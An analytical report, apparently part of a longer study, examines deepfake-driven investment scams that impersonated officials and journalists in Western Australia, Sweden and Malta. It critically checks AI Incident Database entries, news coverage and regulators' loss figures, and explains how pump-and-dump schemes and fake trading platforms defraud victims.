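It is not entirely clear what Consumer Protection WA asked the "domain holder" to remove. Whoever controls a domain, or web address, can take down a website but not a YouTube advertisement, which Google or the advertiser would have to remove. The team had probably traced the site behind the advertisement. The holder of a scam site's domain would normally be the scammer, who is unlikely to cooperate. However, WA ScamNet's *Year in review 2025*, an annual report from the watchdog's scam unit, says that in another case staff reported fraudulent websites "to the domain holders for take down", so the office may use the term for the companies that register or host websites.

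It is not known whether the request succeeded. Blake compared the work to a "giant game of whack-a-mole", in which advertisements reappear as soon as her office gets them taken down. A scammer who loses a website can put the same video and script on a new one, and the watchdog then has to wait for another report and trace another address.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2026) removed more than 19,400 online scams nationwide in the financial year to June 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. They included 7,051 fake investment platforms, or about 19 a day. Some of the increase may reflect ASIC's greater effort, so the number of scams did not necessarily triple. At this volume, however, a single removal in Perth could make little difference.

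Blake wanted the platforms to stop such advertisements before anyone saw them. She said they had the tools, resources and data to do so, and were making "huge amounts of money off of criminal activity". The ABC reported her remarks alongside recent revelations about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. But the Cook advertisement ran on YouTube, which Google owns, and nobody has reported what Google earned from it.

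Neither news report contains a response from Google or YouTube about the Cook advertisement. In August, a Google spokesman told the Australian Financial Review that the Albanese advertisement appeared to have been removed. He said that Google prohibits advertisements that falsely claim a public figure's endorsement, and that it had blocked or removed 5.1 billion advertisements worldwide in 2024 through human and automated review. The Cook advertisement, which broke the same rule, ran on YouTube three months later.

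Google reported removing 438.6 million advertisements and suspending 594,000 advertiser accounts in Australia in 2025, according to Mediaweek's *Google details AI push against harmful ads* (2026). These totals cover every kind of rule-breaking, so they don't show how many fake endorsements reached viewers or how long the Cook video stayed up.

### No reported victims, and the state's loss figures

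Neither ABC News nor Lane mentions anyone who paid, and the only member of the public in either account is the person who reported the advertisement. The AI Incident Database lists "Australian investors" and "Truth" among those harmed, but its source identifies no investors. The entry can be read as a record of attempted fraud, but its list of harmed parties is not evidence that anyone lost money.

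No victims appear in the press coverage, but that is not strong evidence that there were none. Both articles are based on what officials knew within about two days of the tip, and a fake trading platform can take months to drain someone's savings. Anyone who had paid $400 that week would probably still have been seeing fake gains in their account.

WA ScamNet publishes state totals for investment scams of all types. The figures for 2024 and part of 2025 come from Consumer Protection WA's *Celebrity fakes and crypto cons drive $30m loss to investment scams* (2025), a statement dated 19 August, almost three months before the Cook advertisement came to light. The full-year figures for 2025 come from the annual review.

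| Period | Victims of investment scams | Amount lost | Largest reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 76 | Nearly $19.4 million | More than $10 million |
| 2025, up to the August statement | 48 | $10.8 million | $6.5 million |
| 2025, full year | 83 | $13,749,679 | $6.5 million |

The full-year figures exceed the August figures by 35 victims and about $2.9 million, including a single $800,000 loss in December. This difference covers all investment scams and should include any loss to the Cook advertisement that a Western Australian reported to WA ScamNet in 2025. It is only a rough ceiling on losses to the advertisement, because some victims report late, go to the federal service, Scamwatch, or tell nobody.

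WA ScamNet also revises its database. The annual review for 2025 puts losses to all scams at $24.1 million, 12% less than in 2024. But the total first published for 2024, which still appears in WA ScamNet's *Scam Review Reports*, was $29.1 million. Measured against that total, the fall would be 17%, so the office has evidently lowered its 2024 figure since then.

A few very large losses dominate the investment scam totals, so the annual figures are a poor guide to whether the public is losing more money to deepfake advertisements. Without the largest loss in each year, the total is roughly $9.4 million for 2024 and $7.2 million for 2025.

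The loss of more than $10 million happened in 2024 and has no connection with Cook. Consumer Protection WA said it began with a fake video of a celebrity endorsement. The victim made a small payment and supplied identification to set up an account. The scammers built trust by sending some returns and even gifts, then aggressively demanded larger and larger payments for invented fees and taxes. The victim paid by bank transfer and in cryptocurrency. The statement does not name the celebrity or say whether AI was used in the video, so this loss should not be included in a total for deepfakes.

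WA ScamNet's 2025 review describes a $200,000 case with firmer evidence of AI. The victim saw a celebrity on social media endorsing a time-limited offer, then looked up the company and found an overseas business with good reviews. The company was real, but the scammers had copied its name, logos and online content and used a different web and email address. They got remote access to the victim's devices to help set up a trading account. The victim paid in instalments, partly through cryptocurrency machines at local shopping centres, and received small withdrawals along the way.

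When the victim could no longer withdraw money, the scammers asked for taxes and fees and suggested paying them from a retirement fund. The victim refused. A "fund recovery agent" then offered to get the $200,000 back for an upfront fee, which the victim borrowed from family and friends. WA ScamNet, which does not name the celebrity, identified the original video as AI-generated only afterwards.

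The case also shows a weakness in the usual advice to check whether a company has a licence. In The Sydney Morning Herald's *Leah Thought She Prevented a Scam. Then Her 'Bank' Called* (2026), Blake pointed out that celebrities would need a financial services licence to recommend investments, which is a good reason to ignore their endorsements. But a victim who looks up the company may find a genuine firm whose identity the scammers are using. ASIC warns that some scammers quote another business's licence number, and advises people to check that the details on its register match those of the business making the offer.

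The Herald also reports that "Artificial intelligence-related scams" took $257,819 from 20 Western Australians in 2025. WA ScamNet gives those figures for bank impersonation scams and says AI and stolen data appear to be an emerging feature of them. Some of the 20 cases may not have involved AI, and the $257,819 excludes the $200,000 investment case, which did. Western Australia has no published total for losses to deepfakes.

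### Was Cook impersonated again in 2026?

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's page on the premier, *Roger Cook*, still listed only Incident 1261. That entry relies on one news story, so a second deepfake that no journalist covered would probably be missing from the database.

Cook issued another scam warning in April 2026, about someone called "Helen" who claimed to be a friend, but that scam didn't involve an imitation of Cook. The headline of The Australia Today's *Premier Cook warns* (2026) attributes $24 million in losses to her, but that was the state's total for all scams in 2025.

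Cook is also missing from ASIC's list of the public figures scammers impersonated most in the year to June 2026, a period that includes the November advertisement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese came first. The list is based on reports to Scamwatch, which recorded losses of $7.4 million to scams using the people named. ASIC says scammers change whom they impersonate to suit the news, and Cook is much less well known than Albanese outside Western Australia.

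## Sweden: a financial journalist's face and share-price manipulation

In 2025, scammers on social media posed as well-known figures in Swedish finance, including the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder, and told people which shares to buy. Unlike the investments on Cyprus's fake trading platforms, these shares were real, and savers could buy them on a stock exchange through ordinary brokers.

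### Mellqvist, Mårder and other "profiles"

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256* has four news reports, while the entry on Roger Cook has only one, but the four are not all independent of one another. Two come from the public broadcaster Sveriges Radio, one in Swedish and one in English, and the news site Omni took its main quotation from Sveriges Radio's news programme Ekot. The fourth, from the broadcaster TV4, reported that fraudsters had used AI to create false profiles, including one of Mårder, who said that it hurt. Atherton dated the incident 24 October 2025 because TV4's story was the earliest he had found, and noted that the fraud had reportedly gone on throughout the year.

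It is harder to tell what people saw on their screens. The archive's machine translation of a Sveriges Radio headline, *Small savers defrauded out of half a billion* (2025), continues "fraudsters AI-fakes financial profiles". An English reader will think of fake accounts, but in Swedish a *profil* can be either a social network account or a well-known person, and a *finansprofil* is somebody well known in finance, so the original was probably about faked people. Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, describes both in its consumer protection report, *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026), writing that the advertisements use fake accounts with Swedish finance personalities to gain credibility.

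The difference matters because a fake account needs only a name and a photograph, which anyone can copy without AI. Atherton wrote of "fabricated videos and profiles". The English-language report, Sveriges Radio's *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025), mentions deepfake advertisements and says scammers used AI to deepfake Mellqvist's identity. But neither it nor Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025) describes a particular video. The full radio reports are audio, so listeners may have heard more than the archive's short texts contain.

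The Guardian wrote of Swedish "journalists", and the plural is probably right, though Mellqvist is the only journalist Atherton named. *News publishers file criminal complaint against Mark Zuckerberg over scam ads* (Ponsford, 2025), in the trade magazine Press Gazette, reports that the publishers' group Utgivarna complained to the police in November 2025 about advertisements on Meta's platforms that misused journalists and media brands. Utgivarna represents the public broadcasters, TV4 and the national associations of newspapers and magazines, so the problem clearly went beyond one reporter, although Ponsford names no other Swedish journalist. The advertisements in the complaint also promoted cryptocurrency, so some may belong to a different fraud from the one in Incident 1256.

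### How a pump and dump works

The method is much older than deepfakes. Amalia Krantz, a fraud expert at the bank Nordea, calls it "nothing new" and says it comes in waves.

The manipulation depends on a share that few people trade. A large company's shares have so many buyers and sellers that an order for a few thousand dollars makes no difference to the price. A tiny company may have only a few shares on offer at any moment, each at a slightly higher price than the last. A sudden run of buyers uses up the cheapest offers and then has to pay more, so the price climbs although nothing about the business has changed. According to Finansinspektionen, the Swedish cases mostly involved very small companies with shares listed in the United States.

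The organisers first buy shares while the price is low. They then run advertisements in which a familiar investor seems to offer advice, and invite anyone who responds to join a closed chat group. Their first tips there earn members small profits. These profits are real, unlike the invented balance on a fake trading platform, so members can withdraw the money.

Members then get a "hot" tip about a company whose shares are supposedly about to soar. They buy, which raises the price and makes the tip seem right. Meanwhile, the organisers sell their own shares to the members and disappear. Hardly anyone outside the group wants the shares at the new price, so when members try to sell, they find few buyers and the price collapses.

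Shares in Pheton Holdings rose sharply from early June 2025 and peaked at just over $32. One Wednesday in late July, they fell by almost 97% after the market opened, closing at $1.10, according to TradeInformer's *Pheton* (2025). It was the fifth share-price manipulation scheme of this kind known to the trade publication, and all five used small companies based in East Asia.

In TradeInformer's account, the scammers seem to push up the price before they bring people into the chat groups, whereas Finansinspektionen says the members' own purchases cause the rise. The two methods can work together, since a share that is already climbing makes a more convincing tip. It is unclear whether any Swedish savers bought Pheton.

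### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose organisers quietly buy 400,000 shares in a small company at $1 each, for a total of $400,000. The 300 members of their chat group then each spend $10,000 on the tipped shares, or $3 million in total. The members' buying pushes up the price, so they pay an average of $6 a share and get 500,000 shares.

The organisers supply 400,000 of these shares and receive $2.4 million, a profit of $2 million. The other 100,000 come from people who already owned the share and are happy to sell at such a good price. They receive $600,000.

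The buying then stops and the price falls to $0.60. The members' shares are now worth $300,000, so each member has lost $9,000 of the original $10,000.

Together they have lost $2.7 million, $700,000 more than the organisers made. Earlier shareholders, who may have known nothing about the scheme, gained $500,000 of that difference. The other $200,000 arises because the share ended up below its starting price. On a fake trading platform, the scammers keep almost everything the victims pay, but in a pump and dump, savers' losses are a poor measure of the scammers' income. This applies to the Swedish total too.

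### Why the purchase looks ordinary to a bank

A bank has some chance of noticing when a victim of a fake trading platform sends money to a stranger, often abroad. In a pump and dump, the victim can instead pay money into their own account with a licensed broker, order a listed share and receive it at the market price. New Zealand's financial regulator, FMA (2025), described a similar campaign in which Facebook and Instagram advertisements impersonated local business leaders and the organisers encouraged people to use reputable trading platforms.

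Most of the usual advice, such as checking the broker's licence or looking up the company, is useless here because the broker is licensed and the company is a real business listed on an exchange. The false parts are the tip and the identity of the person giving it.

The same feature may keep these losses out of the statistics on payment fraud. In its chapter on payments, Finansinspektionen states that fraudsters, whatever their method, need some kind of payment service to get the consumer's money. That is true of fake platforms, but the organisers of a pump and dump make their money by selling shares on a stock exchange, and the victim's bank may see only a deposit with a broker.

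Swedish payment fraud fell to just under SEK 575 million in the first half of 2025, 36% less than a year earlier. Finansinspektionen thinks the fall is probably due to greater public awareness and to bank measures such as limits and delays on transfers. Pump and dumps rose sharply in the same year. Scammers may have switched to this method, which those controls barely affect, but the timing is the only evidence of a switch, and Finansinspektionen does not suggest there was one.

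Victims also have little chance of getting money back from a bank. Payment users bore about 70% of payment fraud losses in the first half of 2025, and people tricked into making a payment often get nothing because they approved it themselves. Proposed EU rules could entitle more of them to compensation, but rules about fraudulent payments seem unlikely to help someone who bought real shares through a legitimate broker.

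Brokers are in a better position to notice, because several hundred customers buying the same obscure American share on one morning should stand out. In 2025, Finansinspektionen worked with the industry to ensure that firms blocked trading when they suspected a pump and dump. Blocking trades is a more suitable remedy than a warning about a website, but it has to happen before the organisers sell. It is unclear how many purchases the blocks prevented.

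### What the SEK 500 million covers

According to the title of Incident 1256, 5,000 Swedish investors lost 500 million kronor because of deepfake advertisements. Atherton put the sum at about US$52.5 million. Sveriges Radio had reported the same totals for pump-and-dump schemes on social media, and Omni attributed the figures to Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator.

In its consumer protection report of 22 April 2026, the Swedish financial supervisor Finansinspektionen estimates that about 5,000 Swedes together lost more than SEK 500 million to pump-and-dump fraud in 2025. It mentions fake accounts as one way organisers find victims, but it does not mention AI in that passage or limit the estimate to people who saw a deepfake.

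A later article again changed what the figure referred to. *Finfluencers, AI-bedrägerier och 500 miljoner försvunna* (Staunstrup, 2026), which is about social media personalities who give financial tips, presented it as the loss to social media fraud and credited it to the television broadcaster SVT.

| Source | People | Loss in 2025 | Fraud described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sveriges Radio, Swedish report | At least 5,000 | Half a billion kronor | Pump and dump, using fake "financial profiles" |
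| Sveriges Radio, English report | At least 5,000 | Half a billion kronor | Pump and dump, using deepfake advertisements |
| AI Incident Database | At least 5,000 | Around SEK 500 million | Pump and dump through purported deepfake advertisements on Meta's platforms |
| Finansinspektionen | About 5,000 | More than SEK 500 million | Pump and dump |
| Staunstrup | None given | Around SEK 500 million | Fraud on social media |

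SEK 500 million is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of losses from pump and dumps of all kinds. Some victims presumably responded to deepfakes, but nobody has published how many. Others may have seen an ordinary photograph of a famous investor, or joined a chat group without seeing an advertisement. By the archive's but-for test, many of these losses might have happened in much the same way without AI.

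The press reported the estimate in late 2025 as the total so far that year, yet Finansinspektionen's figure for the whole year is practically the same. The frauds may have slowed down, or both numbers may be too rounded to show the difference. Finansinspektionen may also have reused the earlier estimate, in which case the true total for the year could be higher. It gives no method alongside the figure.

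The figure of 5,000 victims cannot come from police reports of investment fraud alone. Police received about 3,900 of these reports in 2025, covering every type of scheme. Even if each report had concerned a different pump-and-dump victim, more than 1,000 victims would be unaccounted for. Finansinspektionen may have used information from brokers, who can see which customers bought a share before it collapsed.

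The average loss works out at about SEK 100,000 (US$10,500 at Atherton's exchange rate), which is plausible for one bad share purchase. It is roughly a quarter of the average for investment frauds reported to the police, about SEK 410,000. This may be because callers from a fake platform can keep asking for more money over many months, whereas a share-price fraud tends to end when the price collapses. People with smaller losses may also be less likely to go to the police. A few very large losses could mean that the typical loss was much smaller than SEK 100,000.

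### Is it part of the 1.5 billion?

About 200 financial institutions told Finansinspektionen of suspected and confirmed investment fraud worth around SEK 1.5 billion in 2025. This larger figure may not include pump and dumps at all, so they can't be assumed to make up a third of it.

Finansinspektionen's 2024 report to the government, *Motverkande av investeringsbedrägerier*, defined investment fraud as a scheme with no real investment and no real company behind it. A pump and dump in listed shares falls outside that definition. In 2026, however, the supervisor discussed pump and dumps under the heading of investment fraud, directly after the 1.5 billion figure, without saying whether the institutions had included them. The total is still 1.5 billion if they had, but closer to 2 billion if they had not.

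The police figures do not resolve this. Police put the proceeds of the investment frauds reported to them in 2025 at about SEK 1.6 billion. That total excludes a single report of SEK 6 billion about a pension fund's investment in the battery maker Northvolt, which would have made it almost five times as large. Northvolt was a real company, so people evidently report losses in real companies as investment fraud, whatever the supervisor's definition. The 3,900 reports probably include some pump and dumps.

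Swedish police received 16% more reports of investment fraud in 2025 than in 2024, but about as many as in 2023. The proceeds in 2025 were lower than in 2023, when police put them at about SEK 2.3 billion. So neither the reports nor the proceeds grew steadily as deepfakes improved. Finansinspektionen describes a steep rise only for pump and dumps.

### The complaint against Meta

Mellqvist told Ekot that he felt "great frustration" and thought it sad that large companies did not take a hard line. He criticized Meta for failing to act against the fake profiles. Sveriges Radio reported that he was also frustrated by the damage to his professional reputation.

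Utgivarna reported Meta to the police on 28 November 2025, accusing it of fraud, complicity in fraud and preparation for fraud, and arguing that it earns large sums from publishing the advertisements. Thomas Mattsson, the group's vice chair, told Ponsford that publishers had used Meta's reporting tools and visited its London office, but that Meta responded slowly or not at all. He doubted that moderators without knowledge of Swedish media could tell whether a screenshot came from a Swedish newspaper's website. When Meta's representatives compared the company to a road builder who is not responsible for speeding drivers, he answered that it was more like a drug smuggler supplying other gangs.

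This is partly a dispute between businesses, and two of the newsrooms whose stories are in the archive, Sveriges Radio and TV4, are members of Utgivarna. The complaint may still be right, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to Finansinspektionen's account of the fraud.

Meta told Ponsford that fighting scams was a top priority. It said it had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025, that user reports of them had fallen by more than half in 15 months, and that it was using facial recognition to find advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. None of these figures is specific to Sweden, and in its reply Meta did not explain how long it took to act on the Swedish publishers' reports.

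The headlines about a criminal complaint against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refer to a report that Utgivarna made to the police. No prosecutor had charged anyone. When Ponsford asked who could be held responsible, Mattsson said that Zuckerberg could be, "in theory". It is unclear whether the police opened an investigation. The organisers of the scams are even harder to hold responsible. EU market abuse rules forbid pump and dumps, but Finansinspektionen says the schemes are very difficult to stop in practice because they cross borders.

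### Finansinspektionen's warnings

Finansinspektionen's usual powers are of little use against scammers. In 2024 it told the government that it supervises the firms it licenses and can punish them for breaking the rules, but that sanctions have no effect on a company that doesn't exist. The police are responsible for investigating the fraud itself. Finansinspektionen therefore relies mainly on issuing warnings and pressing licensed firms to protect their customers.

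It has tried advertising on social media, the same channel the scammers use. A campaign in late 2023 appeared 8.2 million times to 1.3 million users, many of whom clicked through to learn more. These figures measure the campaign's reach but not how many people later recognised a scam.

Finansinspektionen also keeps a public warning list. By 2024 it was adding thousands of names and websites a year, mostly based on information from foreign authorities. Some firms closed their websites after being listed, and the supervisor suspected that they would soon return under new names. In June 2026 it warned of 66 operators, with names such as "Global BR Finance", that promised quick profits from AI-driven trading, according to Realtid's *FI varnar* (2026). By August it had warned of 197 suspected fraudsters that year, according to Johansson's *FI* (2026), published on the legal news site Dagens Juridik.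 This is far fewer than the thousands added each year by 2024, perhaps because the count leaves out warnings passed on from abroad.

The 66 operators advertised AI software that they claimed could trade profitably, which is different from using AI to imitate a journalist. The list is also a weak defence against pump and dumps, since it would not normally include the broker or the company whose shares are being promoted. It is also difficult to list an organiser who is known only by someone else's name and photograph.

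Finansinspektionen planned to inform the public about deepfakes during 2026. Since 1 March, a new law has made it a crime to run a financial business without permission, punishable by up to two years in prison, or six in serious cases, Staunstrup reports. The law fits a fake trading platform better than a chat group that sends people to a licensed broker.

In November 2026, Finansinspektionen announced a survey of how 170 financial firms detect and counter investment fraud, according to *Investeringsbedrägerier* (Karlgren, 2026), an article on the business site Dagens PS. Finansinspektionen is asking the firms about their routines for spotting and reporting suspicious events and how they vet their business partners. Jimmy Kvarnström of Finansinspektionen said it wanted to find out where firms need to improve.

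In 2024, the police told Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, that it was important to stop these frauds as early as possible. In a pump and dump, that often means stopping the advertisement before anyone has joined a chat group or opened an account with a broker. But Finansinspektionen limited its proposals that year to itself and the firms it supervises, and noted that companies that sell online advertising space were outside that remit.

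## Malta, Greece, Guernsey and Thailand: other officials and news presenters

Maltese police arrested a suspect in a fraud that used a deepfake of Prime Minister Robert Abela, while no arrests are known over the videos in Cyprus, Western Australia or Sweden. A woman who had lost her savings then testified in court, describing the calls and payments in order. Her testimony shows much more about how such a scheme works than the second-hand accounts from Cyprus.

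### What the victim told the court

On 22 July 2025, the woman saw a Facebook video in which Abela seemed to promote a trading scheme, according to Times of Malta's *Woman scammed of €53k lifesavings after watching deepfake videos* (2025). Two days later she saw similar videos of former opposition leader Simon Busuttil, former prime minister Joseph Muscat and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Busuttil and Muscat had led rival parties, so the scheme appeared to have support from both sides of Maltese politics.

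She clicked the link and entered her mobile number. Within seconds, an English speaker called from a British number, encouraged her to invest €250 and asked for her card and account details. Her first transfer, from a BNF Bank account, failed. The caller calmed her down, and she paid from an HSBC account instead.

On 28 July a "financial advisor" calling herself Maria Lipinski took over. She phoned every day and had the woman install Telegram, a messaging app, and AnyDesk, a legitimate program that lets one person control another's computer remotely. Lipinski described gold as safer than bitcoin, and the money supposedly went into gold through a platform called "Wealth Xpert", where the woman's account showed a profit of €30 a day.

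A profit of €30 a day on €250 is an absurdly high return of 12% a day, but it comes to only €210 a week, and the videos had promised €1,000. The woman asked why she was not making more, and Lipinski told her to invest €50,000. The promise in the videos therefore still helped the scammers after her first payment, because it made even this return look too small.

She agreed to €25,000 and said she could pay only in cash, because she kept her money at home. Lipinski claimed that couriers collected only sums over €50,000, but then agreed to send one. The two women arranged a handover in the main square of Żurrieq, a town in southern Malta. Lipinski told her not to speak to the courier and not to meet near her home, "for everyone to be safe". She handed over the money in a brown envelope and got no receipt.

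Next, a man called "Pablo" from Argentina supposedly put €40,000 into her account for a bitcoin deal, and the profit shown on screen jumped. When she tried to withdraw money, Lipinski said "financial insurance" had frozen everything and releasing it would cost €30,000. The woman could raise €16,000. Lipinski offered to make up the rest with €10,000 left by another client and €4,000 from trading.

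Lipinski then told the woman that the funds could not be released because €10,000 of her money was borrowed, and that she had 48 hours to replace it or lose everything. This time the minimum for a courier was €15,000, but the scammers accepted €12,000.

| Amount | How she paid | What it was supposedly for |
|---|---|---|
| €250 | Bank transfer | First investment |
| €25,000 | Cash to a courier | Higher profits |
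| €16,000 | Cash to a second courier | Releasing the frozen funds |
| €12,000 | Cash to a Polish woman | Replacing the other client's money |

The four payments add up to €53,250, the total she gave in court. She paid more than half of that either in charges for recovering money she believed she had or to increase how much of it she could withdraw. The €52,000 given in reports of the earlier hearing was presumably an estimate.

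The account now showed that she would get 95% of her payment back. Then a woman claiming to work for Euroclear, a real financial company in Belgium, demanded €20,000 within five days and threatened to sue her for money laundering. The victim finally told her daughter, who looked at the messages and emails and immediately said that ChatGPT had written them.

The daughter's judgement suggests that the scammers may have used AI in the correspondence as well as in the videos, though it is not a technical test. They apparently did not need AI to build the relationship. The woman never had a video call with Lipinski and knew her only from her voice, messages and a photograph. Even so, she told the court, "You'd think we were great friends." Lipinski had confided that she wanted to change employers and would take the woman with her as a client.

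### The arrest and the charges

Police asked the woman to stay in touch with the scammers because she was their first victim to deal in cash. Someone has to collect cash in person, whereas a bank transfer can cross several borders in minutes. Officers gave her €10,000 in counterfeit notes for a controlled delivery, a handover that police allow and watch. The courier postponed by a day, saying she was ill. Officers arrested the courier when she took the money in Żurrieq.

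The accused was Kateryna Izotkina, a 24-year-old Ukrainian with a British residence permit and no fixed address in Malta. She pleaded not guilty to money laundering, fraud, making illicit gains and involvement in organised crime, according to Newsbook's *Ukrainian woman accused of using deepfake PM video in cryptocurrency scam* (2025). Her lawyer requested bail, arguing that she had cooperated and that the police already had the evidence. The prosecution answered that the victim had not yet testified and that Izotkina might flee or tamper with evidence. The magistrate kept her in custody and froze €63,000 of her assets. No verdict is known.

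The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1289* is titled "Malta's Prime Minister Robert Abela Reportedly Deepfaked by a Ukrainian National". The court reports do not support the claim that a Ukrainian national made the deepfake. MaltaToday's *Woman arraigned after several scammed by AI video featuring Robert Abela* lists no charge for making or publishing a video, and no reporter describes evidence that Izotkina made or published one.

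Izotkina may not have been the person who talked the woman into paying. At the first hearing, police told the court that the suspect had been asking the victim for more money, but the victim testified that Lipinski made the demands and that she had never seen Izotkina before the police operation. Soon after the arrest, while Izotkina was in custody, Lipinski phoned the victim, threatened her and promised to get the courier released. If the victim recognised the voice correctly, at least two people were involved. Izotkina's known part was to collect an envelope of counterfeit notes. The earlier €53,000 in cash apparently went to other couriers.

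She may still be guilty, since a courier can knowingly take part in a fraud, and prosecutors may have evidence that the press has not reported. But "deepfaked by" implies that she made the deepfake, which nobody has alleged in court, so far as the reports show. Atherton's wording is probably a shorter, more dramatic version of "arrested over a scam that used a deepfake".

His list of the AI systems involved has a similar problem. It includes Telegram and AnyDesk, which the scammers used for messages and remote access, but leaves out ChatGPT, the only AI product anyone in the case named.

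The number of victims is uncertain too. The police inspector said that several people had fallen for the Abela video, but the reports give a loss for only one. MaltaToday's *Woman lost her entire lifesavings in deepfake scam featuring Robert Abela* covers the same testimony as Times of Malta and gives the same sums, so it supports the account of what she said but does not identify a second victim.

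### Why the trail stopped at a courier

Members of Malta's cybercrime unit told MaltaToday (2026) that the makers of deepfakes are hard to find. Investigators may work out which tool produced a video, but they then need to find out which account used it, and then who was behind the account. That person is usually abroad. Requests to other countries take months, and companies may refuse to hand over data without a court order.

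The officers want AI tools to mark everything they generate with an invisible watermark that identifies the tool. This would help with the first step, but by the officers' own description, that step still leaves investigators far from identifying a suspect. Scammers could also choose software that adds no watermark.

In the same interview, the officers discussed an international operation that Europol, the EU's police agency, announced in December 2025. Four Maltese victims had lost almost €500,000 to a scam that used deepfakes of celebrities, and a suspect had travelled to Malta to collect cash from one of them. This sounds much like the Izotkina case, especially since police had never before had a victim who paid in cash. If it is the same case, the woman's €53,250 was about 11% of the four victims' losses.

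The Malta Police Force's official statement, *Maltese Police play important role in Europol international operation* (2025), puts the four losses at €493,750 and describes fake advisors, remote-access tools and payments by bank, card and cryptocurrency. It does not mention cash, deepfakes or Abela, so the connection remains a guess.

Malta's government announced in January 2026 that it was preparing amendments against the malicious use of deepfakes, according to The Malta Independent's *Criminalising the malicious use of deep fakes* (2026). Abela said in February that the Justice Ministry would present a bill. A new offence might give prosecutors a charge to bring against the maker of a video, but in this case they already had enough possible charges and did not have the maker.

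Lovin Malta reported that Alex Agius Saliba, a member of the European Parliament and deputy leader of Abela's Labour Party, wanted the EU to act against social networks that earn money from scam ads. None of the reports from the court includes a comment from Meta, Facebook's owner.

### An earlier victim who won against his bank

Scammers had been using Abela's face for some time. An older entry in the AI Incident Database, number 935, describes a video made from real 2022 interview footage of Abela and the journalist Mark Laurence Zammit. AI-generated voices replaced their words and made both men appear to endorse an investment.

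In November 2023, a 45-year-old man saw a Facebook video of the prime minister and a journalist recommending an investment, and lost about €70,000 in eight days. It may have been the same video, but Illum's report on the court case that followed, *Tilef €70,000 fi tmint ijiem wara li emmen filmat falz*, does not name the journalist.

He began with €260. A "trader" then befriended him on WhatsApp, chatting about horses and buying property in Malta as well as investments. Like the woman in Żurrieq, he installed AnyDesk. He opened it when told to and passed on the security codes his bank sent. The scammers called up to 15 times a day to make him raise his payment limits. When the bank asked why, he repeated the answer the scammers had given him. They also asked for €20,000 in "tax" and suggested he borrow it from his fiancée or parents.

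The man earned about €1,900 a month. In nearly two years he had made only two withdrawals from the account that received his wages, one of €20 and one of €250. Then €50,000, more than twice his annual pay, left his accounts in two days, mostly to the payment app Revolut and cryptocurrency platforms. He recovered €5,000.

He complained to Malta's Arbiter for Financial Services, who settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The Arbiter decided that the pattern should have made the bank suspicious. Bank of Valletta appealed, arguing that he had authorised the payments and lied to it in the hope of a profit. In October 2026, Illum reported that the Court of Appeal had rejected the appeal. The court accepted that the man had been careless, but the bank still had to compensate him for part of the loss.

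This is a better result than most victims can expect, because banks in Cyprus and Sweden rarely repay people who approved a transfer themselves. It depended on a record of payments that were very different from the man's usual ones. The woman in Żurrieq paid almost everything in cash that she kept at home, so her banks saw little that they could have stopped. Because she paid in cash, the police had someone to arrest, but she probably had a weaker claim against a bank.

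### NethertoxAGENT and the imitation newspaper

In late October 2025, within hours of Malta's budget day, articles that looked like the Times of Malta's appeared on social media. In them, ministers discussed an AI-powered trading platform called NethertoxAGENT. A single payment of €215 would supposedly guarantee €850 every week.

Times of Malta's *Deepfake scam articles impersonate ministers after Budget Day* (2025) reports that several of the pages contained deepfake videos of the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, with a passable but imperfect copy of his voice. Others showed finance minister Clyde Caruana, foreign minister Ian Borg, Abela and Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament. One article had the byline of a real Times of Malta journalist, Matthew Bonanno.

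In one of the fakes, reporters from MaltaToday, Newsbook, the Malta Independent and the state broadcaster TVM questioned Schembri at length. The fake also included testimonials from well-known financial experts, each with a genuine photograph. Among them were a former governor of the central bank and the chief executive of the Malta Financial Services Authority, the country's financial regulator. Some pages also showed the logos of large Maltese companies and state bodies and presented them as backers.

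The scammers made at least two mistakes. The web address contained the name "sicilyunwrapped" and had nothing to do with a Maltese newspaper. The photo of "Claire", supposedly a 45-year-old shopkeeper who had paid her son's university fees with her profits, showed Rosianne Cutajar, a Labour member of parliament whom many Maltese readers would have recognised. Whoever assembled the page evidently did not recognise her, which suggests that the work was done abroad, by software, or by someone in a hurry.

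The newspaper is a good source on whether the articles were genuine, since it knows what it published, but not on losses, because it names nobody who paid NethertoxAGENT. Yet according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1290*, the scheme was "reportedly inducing financial losses and prompting law enforcement concern". The newspaper's article mentions both only as background on online scams in general, and the one victim it refers to is the woman in the Abela case. Atherton may have attached her loss to the wrong scheme.

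The entry has two reports, but the second, from the fact-checking project MedDMO, opens with the same text as the first, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Malta's financial regulator, the police and the Office of the Arbiter for Financial Services have a joint website with advice on recognising such frauds, according to the Office's *MFSA, Malta Police Force and Office of the Arbiter launch scamalert.mt*. The site covers investment fraud, impersonation and clone firms, which copy a real company's identity. No specific action against the NethertoxAGENT pages is known.

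### What a copied news format adds to a copied face

An imitation news report seems to give viewers much more assurance than a deepfaked minister's word alone, because it implies that a journalist asked questions, an editor approved the answers and the newspaper was willing to put its name to them. The scammers wrote both the questions and the answers in the Schembri interview, so they could have him answer every objection they chose to raise.

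The format also hides the lack of earlier publicity, which the makers of the Roger Cook advertisement had to explain away. The NethertoxAGENT pages make it look as though the press has already covered the scheme. Four other newsrooms appear in the same article, and the regulator's chief executive appears among the satisfied investors. Some people will therefore see no reason to make the checks a careful reader would, such as looking for other coverage or following the advice to consult the regulator.

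Much of this needs no AI. The videos described in the NethertoxAGENT articles showed only Schembri, while the bankers and the regulator appeared in ordinary photographs. An imperfect voice may also matter less when so much else on the page looks right. It is therefore hard to say how much the deepfake contributed, and photographs alone might have fooled many of the same people.

Timing probably helped as well. Just after a budget, people expect to see ministers in the news talking about money.

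A fake article is easier for readers to check than a video that plays inside Facebook, which carries few clues about where it came from. The article must have a web address, and readers can compare it with the newspaper's usual one in a couple of seconds, without having to judge whether anyone's lips or hands look real. The check only helps people who think of it, and opening a link on a phone does not encourage them to.

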